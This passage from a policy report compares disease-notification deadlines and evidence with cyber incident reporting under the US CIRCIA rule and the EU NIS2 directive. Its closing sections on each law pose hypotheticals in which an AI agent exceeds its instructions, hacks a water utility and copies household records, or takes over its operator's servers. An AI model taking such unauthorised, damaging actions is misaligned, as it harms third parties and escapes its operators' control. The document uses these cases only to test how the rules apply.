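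The headline figures somewhat overstate the benefit. Of the roughly 600 cases for which a delay could be calculated by disease, 363 were chlamydia, which the software reported ten days sooner than paper. It was no faster for shigellosis and a day slower for salmonellosis, both of which can spread quickly through contaminated food. The system sent only final results, and for some samples the hospital had to wait for the state laboratory to identify the exact strain.

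Some of the extra reports were also wrong. The software produced four reports of Ebola by misreading the names of other organisms, and all 22 of its rubella reports came from routine tests of immunity in pregnant women. A positive hepatitis test may come from a patient the health department already knows about. The health department has to check these reports, so automation moves part of the work there from the laboratory.

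Automation helps more where the old system was worse. In Indianapolis, paper reports captured only 20% of known cases. In Pittsburgh they captured 65%, and *Automatic Electronic Laboratory-Based Reporting of Notifiable Infectious Diseases* reports 74% for the automated system, a difference that was not statistically significant. Pittsburgh's automated system was four days faster on average, according to Overhage and colleagues. A 2018 review by Swaan and colleagues found that electronic reporting was faster in ten of 13 comparisons, but that none of those ten systems met its deadline.

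This kind of automation works only when a computer can match a test result to a list, so it misses patients who haven't been tested and diseases too new to have a code.

### What changes in the law achieved

Germany provides the clearest example of a shortened deadline. A large outbreak of a dangerous strain of *E. coli* in 2011 showed officials how slowly reports moved between agencies. From March 2013, the law gave local and state health agencies one working day to pass on a case, instead of a week. *Timeliness in the German surveillance system for infectious diseases* (Schumacher, Diercke and colleagues, 2017) examined 665,442 cases from the year before and the year after the change.

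The median time local agencies took to report a case fell from four days to one. After adjusting for factors such as the disease, the software and the day of the week, the researchers estimated that reporting took 54% as long as before. The improvement came soon after the amendment and appeared for every disease, so the law is a likely cause even though there was no comparison group. Agencies maintained data quality on the measures the researchers checked, and corrected each case only slightly more often. They needed no new staff or software, and mainly had to send reports daily instead of weekly.

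Even so, agencies met the new deadline for only 58% of cases. Schumacher and colleagues note that Germany had no routine for handling missed deadlines, and they doubt that one would help. The shorter deadline thus seems to have changed behaviour without much threat of punishment, but these were public agencies whose staff handle reports as part of their job. The same amendment introduced Germany's 24-hour limit for doctors and laboratories. The step that included the arrival of their reports was already getting faster before the amendment, and the researchers saw no further improvement after it.

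Before December 2008, Dutch law required either the doctor or the laboratory to report most diseases, depending on the disease. After that, both had to report, with the same deadline of one working day. *Timeliness of infectious disease reporting, the Netherlands, 2003 to 2017* (Swaan, Wong and colleagues, 2019) analysed 144,066 notifications and found that the share arriving on time rose from 51.3% in 2008 to 82.3% in 2016–2017.

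Adding a second reporter may therefore help more than shortening the deadline, but the Dutch figures can't prove it, because other things could also explain the shorter delays. Delays had been falling since 2003, laboratories were adopting automated reporting, and the national institute had been sending health offices quarterly figures on their delays since 2006. The evidence is clearer for the next step, reporting from the local office to the national institute. The law did shorten some deadlines for that step, for example from a month to a week for malaria, and most of the improvement came in 2009, the first year of the new rules.

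Neither change shortened the longest delay, which is between first symptoms and laboratory confirmation. In the Netherlands, this delay averaged 13.2 days from 2013 to 2017, compared with 0.4 days from confirmation to notification (averaging the medians for each disease). For shigellosis, the median notification delay fell from two days to zero after the reform, but the time to confirm the disease rose from 11 days to 14, so health offices heard about patients no sooner.

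Telling doctors what to look for sometimes shortened this earlier delay. When the national institute sent out alerts about a measles outbreak, the median time to identify a case fell by six days. Guidance on laboratory tests for psittacosis, a lung infection people catch from birds, cut the median time for that disease by 18 days. Alerts made no significant difference in most of the other outbreaks that Swaan and colleagues examined.

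### What a delay costs

Almost all of this research measures speed or completeness, because dates and case counts are already in the reporting system. *Performance of an Electronic Sentinel Surveillance System for Bacterial Gastroenteritis*, a 2026 evaluation of a South Korean system, found that only 1.1% of 10,972 reports missed a seven-day deadline. It notes that this figure does not measure how quickly anyone detects an outbreak. Prevented outbreaks leave no record, so researchers generally need a model to estimate what faster reporting prevents.

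The simplest model assumes that cases double at regular intervals. If the doubling time is *T* and the authorities act after a delay *D*, the number of cases grows by a factor of 2^(*D*/*T*) during the delay. The same formula applies to anything that doubles at regular intervals, including software that copies itself.

For a disease, *T* depends on the reproduction number, *R*, and the serial interval, *S*. *R* is the average number of people each patient infects. *S* is the number of days between the start of symptoms in one patient and in someone they infect. Cases multiply by *R* every *S* days, so *T* = *S* × ln 2 / ln *R*. The table applies this formula to shigellosis, which spreads fast, and hepatitis A, which spreads slowly. The Dutch reporting delays and other values come from *Quantifying Reporting Timeliness to Improve Outbreak Control* (Bonačić Marinović, Swaan and colleagues,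 2015).

| | Shigellosis | Hepatitis A |
|---|---|---|
| Serial interval, *S* | 5 days | 27.5 days |
| Reproduction number, *R* | 3.5 | 3.33 |
| Doubling time, *T* | 2.77 days | 15.8 days |
| Median delay from symptoms to report, *D* | 14.6 days | 8.6 days |
| Growth during the delay, 2^(*D*/*T*) | 39 times | 1.5 times |
| Growth if reports come six days sooner | 8.6 times | 1.1 times |

Switching from a one-week to a one-day deadline could save roughly six days if everyone used all the time allowed. Ten cases of shigellosis would then grow to about 86 by the time of the report instead of about 390, and ten cases of hepatitis A would grow to 11 instead of 15. Real outbreaks grow more slowly than this because people take precautions and some are already immune. The formula also assumes that the authorities stop all transmission the moment they receive a report.

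Bonačić Marinović and colleagues use a more realistic method, which estimates how much of the spread around a patient has already happened when the health department receives the report. They combine the incubation period with the reporting delay to get the range of times between infection and report. They then compare this range with the times at which a patient typically infects others, and calculate the share of those infections that come before the report. They repeat the calculation for the next generation, the infections that the patient's contacts will cause.

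By the time the health department hears about a patient with hepatitis A, that patient has already caused 82% of the infections they are expected to cause directly. For shigellosis, the figure is 96%. Isolating the patient at that point achieves little. The report is useful mainly because officials can trace the patient's contacts and stop them from infecting others.

For infections by those contacts, the share is 14.5% for hepatitis A and 83.6% for shigellosis. An outbreak shrinks if each contact infects fewer than one other person on average, so *R* times this share must be below 1. Hepatitis A passes this test, at 3.33 × 0.145 = 0.48, and shigellosis fails, at 3.5 × 0.836 = 2.9. A stricter test uses *R*² instead of *R*, on the assumption that the report comes too late to prevent any of the patient's own infections. Hepatitis A fails that test, at 1.6, but would pass with a median delay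 of eight days. Shigellosis would need a median delay of three days to pass the first test and one day for the stricter one.

Reporting a day earlier helps more with shigellosis than with hepatitis A under the doubling formula, but less in the contact-tracing model. According to the formula, it cuts the growth in cases by 22% for shigellosis and 4% for hepatitis A. In the contact-tracing model, it cuts the share of infections that come too early to prevent by 2.4% for shigellosis and 9.7% for hepatitis A. The results differ because contact tracers can reach only the people around a known patient, and with shigellosis most of those people have already passed the infection on. A modest improvement helps most when reports are already almost fast enough, as with measles, where each day saved cuts the share by 12.6% and a median delay of five days would pass the easier test. The Dutch median was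 nine days in this study, and Swaan and colleagues later found a median of four for 2013–2017.

Few reporting systems are this fast. The 2018 review included eight studies with suitable data on at least one of the six diseases that Bonačić Marinović and colleagues modelled. None of the eight systems met the stricter test.

Fast reporting also cannot make up for too many missing reports. If a share *u* of cases goes unreported and spreads freely, those cases alone produce *R* × *u* new infections for every case in the outbreak. Once this exceeds 1, the outbreak grows however quickly the other reports arrive. The unreported share must therefore stay below 1/*R*, which is 12.5% for measles if *R* is 8. Allowing for infections before symptoms appear, Bonačić Marinović and colleagues put the limit at 12% for measles and 29% for hepatitis A, the highest of the six diseases. In Doyle's review, an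 average of 51% of US cases of ordinary diseases went unreported, which is above all six limits. Vaccination relaxes the limit by lowering *R*. If enough people are immune that a measles patient infects 1.5 others on average, reporting and contact tracing could in principle still stop an outbreak with up to two thirds of cases unreported.

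## The US rule for critical infrastructure: 72 hours (CIRCIA)

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which became US law in March 2022, will require organisations that run essential services to report serious cyber incidents to the federal government within 72 hours. It does not yet bind private firms, because the duty begins only when a final rule from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) takes effect. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for issuing that rule. Most details below come from the rule CISA proposed in April 2024, and the final version may differ.

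### Why Congress passed the law

Before CIRCIA, the federal government relied largely on victims to report attacks voluntarily. Some industries already had mandatory reporting, but no agency received reports from all of them. According to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026), the attacks on SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline raised concern about this gap, and fears of attacks linked to Russia's invasion of Ukraine made the concern more urgent. Attackers hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network software and gained access to its customers' systems. Colonial Pipeline, a fuel supplier, suffered a ransomware attack, in which criminals disable a victim's systems, or threaten to, and demand payment.

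CISA's proposed rule, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), cites SolarWinds and a similar compromise of the IT company Kaseya as major reasons for the law. Such an attack can have hundreds of victims, many of which see only a minor intrusion on their own network. An agency that receives reports from all of them can recognise a single campaign and warn others, much as a health department can connect cases that different doctors report.

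### The two deadlines

A covered entity must report an incident within 72 hours after it "reasonably believes" that the incident has occurred. It must report a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it, even if the attack itself was too minor to report.

Reasonable belief requires less than confirmation. Many companies asked CISA to start the 72 hours only once they had confirmed an incident, but CISA replied that this would greatly undermine the law's purpose. An organisation may take a limited time for a preliminary analysis. After that, it must report if it has suffered one of the harms listed in the rule and reasonably believes that someone may have caused it without lawful authority, even if it does not yet know the cause. The standard is close to California's for suspected measles, which is that the patient probably has the disease. But CIRCIA applies only after the reporting organisation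 has been harmed, whereas a doctor reports measles to prevent harm to other people.

Suppose a hospital's records system fails at 9 am on a Monday and the staff blame a faulty update. At 3 pm on Tuesday, technicians find that an intruder has encrypted the files. The 72 hours start at this discovery, so the hospital's report is due by 3 pm on Friday. If the hospital pays a ransom at noon on Wednesday, it has 24 hours, until noon on Thursday, to report the payment. But the proposed rule also lets it report the attack and the payment together by the Friday deadline, 51 hours after the payment.

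The first report may be incomplete. The hospital must "promptly" send a supplemental report whenever it learns something substantially new or different, including anything the first report required but the hospital did not yet know. This duty lasts until the hospital notifies CISA that the incident is over and fully resolved. If it pays a ransom after its first report, it must send a supplement within 24 hours.

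A company that knowingly pays a ransom for a victim must tell the victim that the payment has to be reported. The victim remains responsible for reporting it to the government.

### Who would have to report

The proposed rule would apply to any organisation in one of 16 critical infrastructure sectors, such as energy, health care or information technology, that is too large to count as a small business under federal standards. Smaller organisations would also have to report if they meet a criterion for their sector. Organisations covered by these criteria include telephone and internet companies, banks, hospitals with at least 100 beds, water systems that serve more than 3,300 people, and governments of places with at least 50,000 residents. The largest such group is about 72,000 defence contractors, according to *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault,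 2026).

Most of the companies that supply AI agents with computers, money and models would probably be covered entities too. A cloud provider would qualify if it is large or knowingly sells IT services to the federal government, and the same is probably true of a model provider. The sector criteria for finance cover banks and money services businesses, a legal category that includes many payment firms.

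CISA estimated that the rule would cover 316,244 entities, which would file 210,525 reports between 2023 and 2033, or about two reports for every three entities. It would cost $2.6 billion in total, $1.4 billion for industry and $1.2 billion for the government. Industry's largest expense would be reading and understanding the rule, followed by keeping records and then filing reports. The rule's delay has made the 2023–2033 period out of date, but the figures still indicate the scale.

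### What counts as a substantial cyber incident

A covered entity would have to report only a "substantial cyber incident". A cyber incident is an occurrence that, without lawful authority, actually jeopardises an information system or the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the information on it. It is substantial if it leads to any of four kinds of harm to the covered entity.

| Harm to the covered entity | Examples that would probably count |
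|---|---|
| Substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or network | A large theft of data; an intruder with lasting access; ransomware that encrypts a core business system |
| Serious impact on the safety and resilience of operations | A greater risk that a water plant will release a hazardous chemical; false emergency alerts |
| Disruption of business or industrial operations, or of the supply of goods or services | Ransomware that locks a factory out of its control system; customers who cannot reach their accounts for an extended period |
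| Unauthorised access through a compromised cloud provider, managed service provider, other data host or supply chain | An intruder who logs in with a password stolen from an IT contractor; a tampered software update |

The words "substantial" and "serious" require judgement. CISA lists factors such as the type and volume of the data, the duration of the problem and the number of people affected, but gives no numerical thresholds. A public website that fails for a few minutes would not normally count, unless the site is the company's main service. An organisation that is unsure can ask CISA or report the incident anyway.

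The harm must have happened, so CIRCIA excludes near misses such as a phishing email that a filter blocks, a failed login attempt, or malicious software that an antivirus program quarantines before it runs. The attacker's method does not matter, because CISA wants to learn about methods it does not yet know and old ones that have come back into use. It also does not matter whether the organisation considers the affected system critical.

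The proposed definition also excludes three things. The first is lawful government activity, such as a search under a warrant. The second is an extortionist's threat to disrupt a system, if the threat is never carried out. The third is an incident that someone causes in good faith while doing what the system's owner or operator asked. CISA's examples of the third are a contractor who misconfigures a device and causes an outage, and an authorised penetration test (a simulated attack meant to find weaknesses) that does real damage.

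### Compromise through a cloud or managed service provider

A managed service provider runs other organisations' networks. An intruder who compromises one, or a cloud provider, may gain access to all its customers. The proposed rule therefore sets no minimum severity for access through a supplier. A covered entity would have to report such access even with no sign that the intruder had taken data. If the intruder had instead used a flaw in the entity's own software, the entity would have to report only if one of the other three harms followed.

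The duty to report harm to a customer falls on the customer. CISA states that a supplier need not report an incident just because it seriously harmed a customer, even if the intruder came in through the supplier's systems. The supplier must report only if it is a covered entity and suffers substantial harm itself, which could include disruption to its business caused by its customers' combined problems. For example, if ransomware at a medical records company stops a small rural hospital from operating, the hospital must report. The records company may also have to report, but only for the harm to itself.

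This means suppliers do not have to judge how badly an incident has hurt each customer. But the supplier is often the first to know about an incident and may be the only one that knows how many customers it affects. Customers who have not noticed the intrusion have no reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so their 72 hours do not start until the supplier or someone else tells them.

### Contents, use and enforcement

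The organisation must report what it knows about the affected systems, the weakness the intruder exploited, its own defences, the effect on its operations and its response. It must include a sample of any malicious software it has, and identifying information on anyone it reasonably believes to be responsible. It must also state when the incident began and when it detected the incident, so CISA could measure how long detection took.

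The proposal would require organisations to keep logs and other evidence of a reported incident for two years. This would stop them from deleting logs after the usual 90 days or so, but any logs they deleted before noticing the intrusion would still be lost.

CISA must pass each report to the appropriate federal agencies within 24 hours. It must also immediately check reports of continuing threats for technical details that could help others defend themselves, and share these without identifying the victim. It must publish anonymised findings every quarter. CIRCIA therefore keeps reports confidential but requires CISA to warn others, at least in general terms.

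The law protects organisations that report. Reports are exempt from public-records requests, and a regulator may not base an enforcement action on their contents. Submitting a report does not waive legal privilege or create liability. But the government can use reports to investigate and prosecute the attackers. Frank Balonis, a security executive whom Poireault interviewed, points out that the protection does not cover the underlying incident, so a regulator who learns of it another way can still act.

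If CISA suspects that an organisation has failed to report, it can first request information and then issue a subpoena. If the organisation ignores the subpoena, CISA can ask the Attorney General to enforce it in court. Federal contractors also risk losing the right to bid for government work, and anyone who knowingly lies in a report commits a crime. CISA lists no fine for reporting late. Organisations have another reason to answer CISA's initial request, because the protections cover that answer but not one obtained by subpoena.

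### Why the rule is late

CIRCIA gave CISA 18 months from the publication of the proposal, until October 2025, to issue the final rule. CISA then aimed for May 2026, but in February it announced online town halls to collect more comments. *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, attributes the extra time to objections from industry. CISA scheduled the meetings for March and April but held them in June, after a shutdown of its parent department, Homeland Security. In July the government set a new target of September for the final rule.

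CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and the text is not public. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the rule was still pending on 10 November. Such a review can take up to 90 days, in this case until 30 December.

No private firm yet has a duty to report under CIRCIA. Some pipelines, railways, airports and electricity companies already report incidents to CISA under older rules, which the 2024 proposal lists. Mascellino's statement that only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA for now is therefore slightly too narrow.

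### Objections and CISA's replies

Many of the objections concern the number of organisations that would have to report. Many speakers at the town halls wanted CISA to drop the size test and rely on the sector criteria alone. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) reports that CISA made no commitment but repeatedly asked for specific wording. When it announced the meetings, CISA had raised the possibility of removing the test. If it does, a large cloud or model provider that sells nothing to the federal government might no longer have to report, unless it meets another criterion.

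Companies also warned that CISA would receive more minor reports than it could use. Before the proposal, some had suggested limiting the duty to confirmed incidents, malicious incidents, or incidents that affect critical functions. CISA replied that it worried more about too few reports than too many, because it needs a large and varied sample to tell a campaign from isolated attacks, and software can help sort the reports. Its own estimates give this view some support, since even if all 210,525 reports arrived within five years, CISA would receive about 115 a day from the whole country.

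Some companies consider 72 hours too short to collect so much information while they are still fighting an intruder. CISA says they can leave gaps and send supplemental reports. Others fear that a central collection of reports describing defences and unfixed weaknesses would attract attackers. Fein and colleagues took CISA's response as a sign that it might require less detail.

### Overlapping federal requirements

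The most persistent complaint is that reporting requirements are duplicated. In 2024, CISA counted more than three dozen federal requirements to report cyber incidents, with others in preparation. All 50 states also have laws that require some notice of data breaches. The federal rules differ in their triggers, deadlines and recipients. For instance, federal agencies must report to CISA within one hour of discovering an incident, while cloud providers approved for government use must report even suspected incidents to three offices.

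Forthcoming rules will also give federal contractors 72 hours to report breaches involving certain sensitive but unclassified government information (Starks, 2026, *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish line*).

CIRCIA leaves the existing rules in place. A company that already reports to another agency need not also report to CISA if the other report contains substantially similar information and arrives early enough for the agency to share it by CISA's deadline. The two agencies must also have signed an agreement. The proposal did not name any existing rule that would qualify. Disclosure to investors under the SEC's rule, due four business days after a company decides that an incident is material, would probably come too late in most cases.

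The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has held three expert panels on harmonising the rules. *CIRCIA Harmonization*, an account of the latest panel by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, reports that the panel again heard how a utility can have to report a single incident to several agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. CIRCIA also created a council of federal agencies to reduce the overlap. In September 2026, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). The law firm's note *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* cautions that it is still unclear how much CISA has changed.

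Once the final rule takes effect, any federal agency that receives a report of a cyber incident will have to pass it to CISA within 24 hours. CISA may therefore receive two reports of the same incident, one directly from the company and one through another agency, unless the company uses an exception. A second report from the same company adds little, unlike separate reports from a doctor and a laboratory.

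### Would an intrusion by an AI agent be reportable?

Suppose a software company uses an AI agent to look for new customers. The agent rents a server from a cloud provider, exceeds its instructions, breaks into the computers of a water utility and copies the records of 20,000 households. The table applies the 2024 proposal to this case and some variations, assuming all three organisations are covered entities.

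| What the agent does | Must the utility report? | Must the cloud provider report? | Must the software company report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to break into the utility and fails | No | No | No |
| Breaks in from a server it rented normally and copies the records | Yes, probably | No | No |
| Breaks into the cloud provider and uses that access to enter the utility's systems | Yes | Only if its own harm is substantial | No |
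| Takes over the software company's own servers | No | No | Perhaps |

The utility would have to report the theft because it is probably a substantial loss of confidentiality. The definition requires an occurrence without lawful authority and does not mention a human attacker, so an AI agent's intrusion counts just as a criminal's would. If the utility did not know that an agent was involved, its report would describe an ordinary break-in from a rented server. CISA revised its general incident form in November 2026. The new form has questions about malware, social engineering, hacking techniques and insider threats, according to Mascellino, who does not mention one about AI agents.

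The cloud provider suffered no harm if the agent paid its bill and used the server as any customer could. The utility also could not rely on the lower threshold for access through a compromised supplier, because the agent used the provider without compromising it. Even if the provider wanted to report its customer, CIRCIA would not override the Stored Communications Act, a federal law that restricts what online services may disclose about their users. CIRCIA does extend its protections to voluntary reports of cyber incidents, which would help a provider that could describe the attack without disclosing anything the Stored Communications Act protects.

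Of the three, only the software company could know what the agent was told to do, but it would have no duty to report the theft, because a covered entity reports only incidents that it "experiences". If the agent had instead been testing the company's own network, the company could try to rely on the good-faith exclusion, but it would not need to, because the harm was to someone else. The exclusion could matter more to the utility. CISA would excuse customers from reporting the effects of an authorised test on a supplier's system, but the utility was not a customer and had not agreed to any test.

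If the agent took over the company's own servers, the answer would depend on whether it acted "without lawful authority", which is hard to decide when the company installed the agent and gave it passwords. The closest case in the proposal is an employee who gains administrator access without permission, which is reportable if the harm is serious enough. The voluntary federal guidance on control incidents fits this event better.

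If no operator controlled the agent, the first two columns would stay the same and the last would disappear. The duty to report also depends on whether CISA has accepted the suggestion to limit reporting to malicious acts. The software company meant no harm, and it is unclear whether an AI agent can have malicious intent in the legal sense, so under that limit even the utility might not have to report.

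## The EU rule: a 24-hour early warning and later reports (NIS2)

NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, requires organisations in critical sectors to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours, and a final report is due a month after that notification. Member states had to apply NIS2 from 18 October 2024, though many passed the necessary national laws late. CIRCIA still lacks a final rule.

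The directive (available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database) covers "essential" and "important" entities, which differ mainly in how closely authorities supervise them. They include energy suppliers, railways, hospitals, cloud providers and data centres, but not most small companies. Financial firms follow separate rules with shorter deadlines. The directive has no separate category for AI model providers, but one that sells access to its models online may count as a cloud provider.

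A cloud provider answers to only one member state, normally the one where it makes most of its cybersecurity decisions, wherever its servers are. A provider from outside the EU that offers services there must appoint a representative and answers to the representative's country.

### The reports and the reply

Organisations report to the national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) or, in some countries, to another authority.

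| Report | Deadline | Required content |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware | Whether the organisation suspects an unlawful or malicious act, and whether other countries could be affected |
| Incident notification | 72 hours after becoming aware | Updates to the early warning, a first assessment of severity and impact, and any technical traces of the intruder |
| Intermediate report | When the authority asks | Changes in the situation |
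| Final report | One month after the organisation submits the notification | A detailed description, the likely cause, the measures taken and any effects in other countries |

The one-month deadline for the final report runs from the notification, not from when the organisation became aware of the incident. A company that sends its notification after 30 hours must finish its final report nearly two days before one that sends it after 72. If the incident is still going on when the final report is due, the organisation sends a progress report instead, then sends the final report within a month of dealing with the incident.

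The authority must in turn respond without undue delay and, where possible, within 24 hours of receiving the early warning. Its response must include initial feedback and, if the organisation wants it, advice on limiting the damage. The CSIRT must also give technical support on request. If the incident looks criminal, the authority must explain how to report it to the police. This help gives a company under attack a reason to report early besides avoiding a fine, although "where possible" allows an overworked authority to take longer than 24 hours.

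When an incident concerns two or more countries, the authority must tell the other affected countries and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. After consulting the company, it may also warn the public or order the company to do so.

### When the 24 hours begin

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) details what cloud providers, data centres and some other digital companies must report. It treats a company as aware of a significant incident once an initial assessment gives it "a reasonable degree of certainty" that one has occurred. This test is close to EU law's test for personal data breaches and to CIRCIA's reasonable belief standard.

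A company must assess a suspicious event "in a timely manner", whether it detects the event itself or hears about a possible incident from a customer, an authority, a journalist or anyone else. The regulation sets no limit in hours for this assessment, and the time it takes does not count toward the reporting deadline.

### What makes an incident significant

Under NIS2, an incident is an event that compromises data or the services that computer systems provide. It is significant if it has caused, or is capable of causing, severe disruption to the organisation's services, financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to other people or organisations. The words "capable of" make the duty broader than the one CISA proposed, which applies only after harm has happened. In the EU, an intrusion can be reportable before the intruder has done anything beyond gaining access.

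The directive leaves companies in most sectors to judge what is severe or considerable, but the Commission's regulation sets numerical thresholds for cloud providers and data centres.

| Event | Cloud provider must report | Data centre must report |
|---|---|---|
| Complete outage of a service | If it lasts more than 30 minutes | However short it is |
| Partial outage or slowdown | If it lasts more than an hour and affects over 5% of the service's EU users or over 1 million of them, whichever is fewer | If it lasts more than an hour |
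| Compromise of data through a suspected malicious act | However few users it affects | However few users it affects |
| Compromise of data from any other cause | If it affects over 5% of the service's EU users or over 1 million of them, whichever is fewer | Only under the general criteria |
| Compromise of physical access to the building | Only under the general criteria | Always |

The 1 million limit matters only for services with more than 20 million EU users, because for smaller ones 5% is lower. Planned maintenance doesn't count.

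General criteria apply to both kinds of company. One is a direct financial loss of more than €500,000, or more than 5% of annual turnover if the company's turnover is under €10 million. The loss includes overtime, compensation and missed revenue, but not fines or insurance premiums. Smaller incidents count together if they happen at least twice within six months, seem to have the same cause and jointly exceed the threshold. For example, two outages within six months that cost €300,000 each would be reportable if the same fault seemed to cause both.

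A company must also report an incident that could lead to a death, serious harm to someone's health or the theft of the company's trade secrets. The same applies to successful, unauthorised access that the company suspects is malicious and that could cause severe disruption. The Commission's example is an attacker who enters a system in order to disrupt it later.

### Customers, near misses and fines

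NIS2 requires suppliers to warn their customers in some cases, which CISA's proposal mostly does not. Where appropriate, a supplier must notify its customers of a significant incident that is likely to disrupt their service. If a serious threat could affect customers, the supplier must also tell them how to protect themselves. These warnings should be free and easy to understand.

Under Article 30, covered entities may voluntarily report near misses, cyber threats and incidents too small to require a report. Companies outside the directive's scope can also report threats, near misses and significant incidents. The authority handles voluntary reports like compulsory ones but may give the compulsory ones priority. A voluntary report must not create new obligations for the sender.

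NIS2's safe harbour for compulsory reports is narrower than CIRCIA's. Reporting cannot by itself increase a company's liability, but the directive does not stop regulators from using what the report contains. A significant incident can also be grounds for a special audit of an essential entity, so a company that reports frankly may give its supervisor a reason to examine it.

Member states set the maximum fine for failing to report. For essential entities, it must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For important entities, the figures are €7 million and 1.4%. A large cloud provider normally counts as essential, so one with a turnover of €5 billion could be fined €100 million, or more if the member state sets a higher maximum. The directive classes failure to notify a significant incident as a serious infringement. If an essential entity ignores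 orders to comply, the authority can seek to have its chief executive temporarily banned from managing it.

### Separating speed from certainty

The EU chose staged reports because it wanted both speed and detail, which conflict. A quick report helps limit the spread of an incident and lets the victim ask for help, while a detailed one helps others learn from it. A single deadline would have meant giving up some speed or some detail.

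Suppose that at 8 am on a Monday a cloud provider notices a login to an administrator's account from an unfamiliar place. By 2 pm the staff are reasonably certain that an intruder has copied customers' data, but they don't know how the intruder got in or how many customers are affected. By 2 pm on Tuesday the provider must report the incident to the authority and say that it suspects a malicious act and that customers abroad may be affected. It has until Thursday to estimate the severity and another month to explain the cause. Even for the early warning, the provider must be reasonably sure that a significant incident has happened.

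DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital omnibus* (2026), a position paper from Europe's main association of technology companies, argues for a single 72-hour deadline that starts only when a company has confirmed the incident. Companies could still report sooner. According to DIGITALEUROPE, early warnings take staff away from containing the incident and leave authorities with too many incomplete, unusable reports. The association objects more to the number of different deadlines than to their length. It opposed a Commission proposal to extend the deadline for personal data breaches from 72 hours to 96 because that would remove the one deadline companies had come to treat as standard.

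The complaint about repeated reports seems stronger than the complaint about the early warning. A company that has to file updates under several laws while its systems are down loses time it needs. But the early warning is short by design, and under the directive member states are to ensure that reporting doesn't divert staff from more urgent work on the incident. An incomplete report can also still be accurate, and German health agencies maintained the quality of their reports under a much shorter deadline.

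DIGITALEUROPE's proposal would also delay the first report by more than the 48 hours between the two deadlines. If the provider in the example took until 2 pm on Wednesday to confirm the intrusion, its report would be due on Saturday, four days after the early warning is due now. If the number of machines infected by a piece of software doubled every day, the number would be 16 times as large (2⁴) after those four days. The delay would do much less harm if the incident were a failed power supply.

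Figures on the reports authorities receive could help settle the argument, but NIS2 does not require anyone to publish them. Each country sends ENISA an anonymised summary every three months, and ENISA informs national officials of its findings every six months. The directive does not require the summaries to count late reports. Missing reports are harder to count, because researchers would need an independent record of incidents.

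Some countries set much shorter deadlines. Since 2022, India's national response team, CERT-In, has required companies, data centres and government bodies to report a long list of incidents within six hours of noticing or hearing of them. The list includes suspicious activity that affects AI systems. China's rules, in force since November 2025, give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report serious incidents and most other network operators four hours. Neither government appears to have published evidence that its shorter deadline has reduced harm. In India, the six hours begin when the organisation notices the incident, not after an assessment, which may help as much as the short deadline does.

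### Attempts to simplify the system

On 26 May 2026, member states, the Commission and ENISA agreed on common templates for NIS2 reports, according to the European Commission's *NIS2 Cooperation Group adopts common templates for incident reporting* (2026). The Commission plans to make the templates mandatory through a further legal act. *NIS2 and GDPR reporting templates* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, notes that they standardise what companies report but not where or how they send it.

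A company such as an energy supplier with branches in several member states must still report the same attack to the NIS2 authority of every country concerned, since each of those states has jurisdiction over it. Ropes & Gray illustrate this problem with a cloud provider, but that example seems to be wrong because the directive places cloud providers under a single country's jurisdiction.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a more ambitious change as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Companies would submit reports under NIS2, data protection law and several other laws through a single entry point, a website run by ENISA. The proposal would not change NIS2's triggers or deadlines (law firm Kennedys, *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*).

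Commission slides in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) put the initial cost of the site at €6 million, plus €500,000 for each law added later. ENISA would have 18 months to build it, or up to 24 if the site failed a reliability check. The slides put the cost of a national platform at €150,000 to €1.5 million, or more for a complex one. If all 27 member states had to build one from scratch, the total would be about €4 million to €40 million.

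The main objection, ahead of cost, was that a collection of reports on weaknesses across Europe would be valuable to an attacker. American companies have said the same about CISA's collection. The Commission replied that the site could pass reports on without storing them centrally. Several governments still rejected an entry point under ENISA because of its complexity and the risks to national security, according to Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents*. France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden set out their objections in the Council of the EU's *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026).

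The objectors largely won when the member states agreed on 21 October 2026 to replace the single site with an entry point in each country and an EU information point (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). The member states' text also includes steps towards common notification rules, including across borders (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Two European Parliament committees had published a joint draft in June (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026). Parliament as a whole had not agreed its position by late October, and negotiations cannot begin until it does.

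The Commission proposed separate amendments to NIS2 in January 2026. According to a Council of the EU document, they cover scope, definitions, supervision and ransomware reporting. NIS2 currently has no equivalent of CIRCIA's 24-hour deadline for reporting a ransom payment. Parliament and the Council must both approve the amendments, and member states must then change their own laws, so any new duty to report ransomware probably won't take effect soon.

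### When a cloud provider would have to report a rogue agent

Suppose a rogue agent rents a server from an EU cloud provider, pays its bills and breaks into a water utility in another member state. The utility must report the intrusion if it could severely disrupt the water supply or cause considerable damage to other people. The cloud provider doesn't have to report it, because Article 23 covers incidents that significantly affect the provider's own services, and those worked normally.

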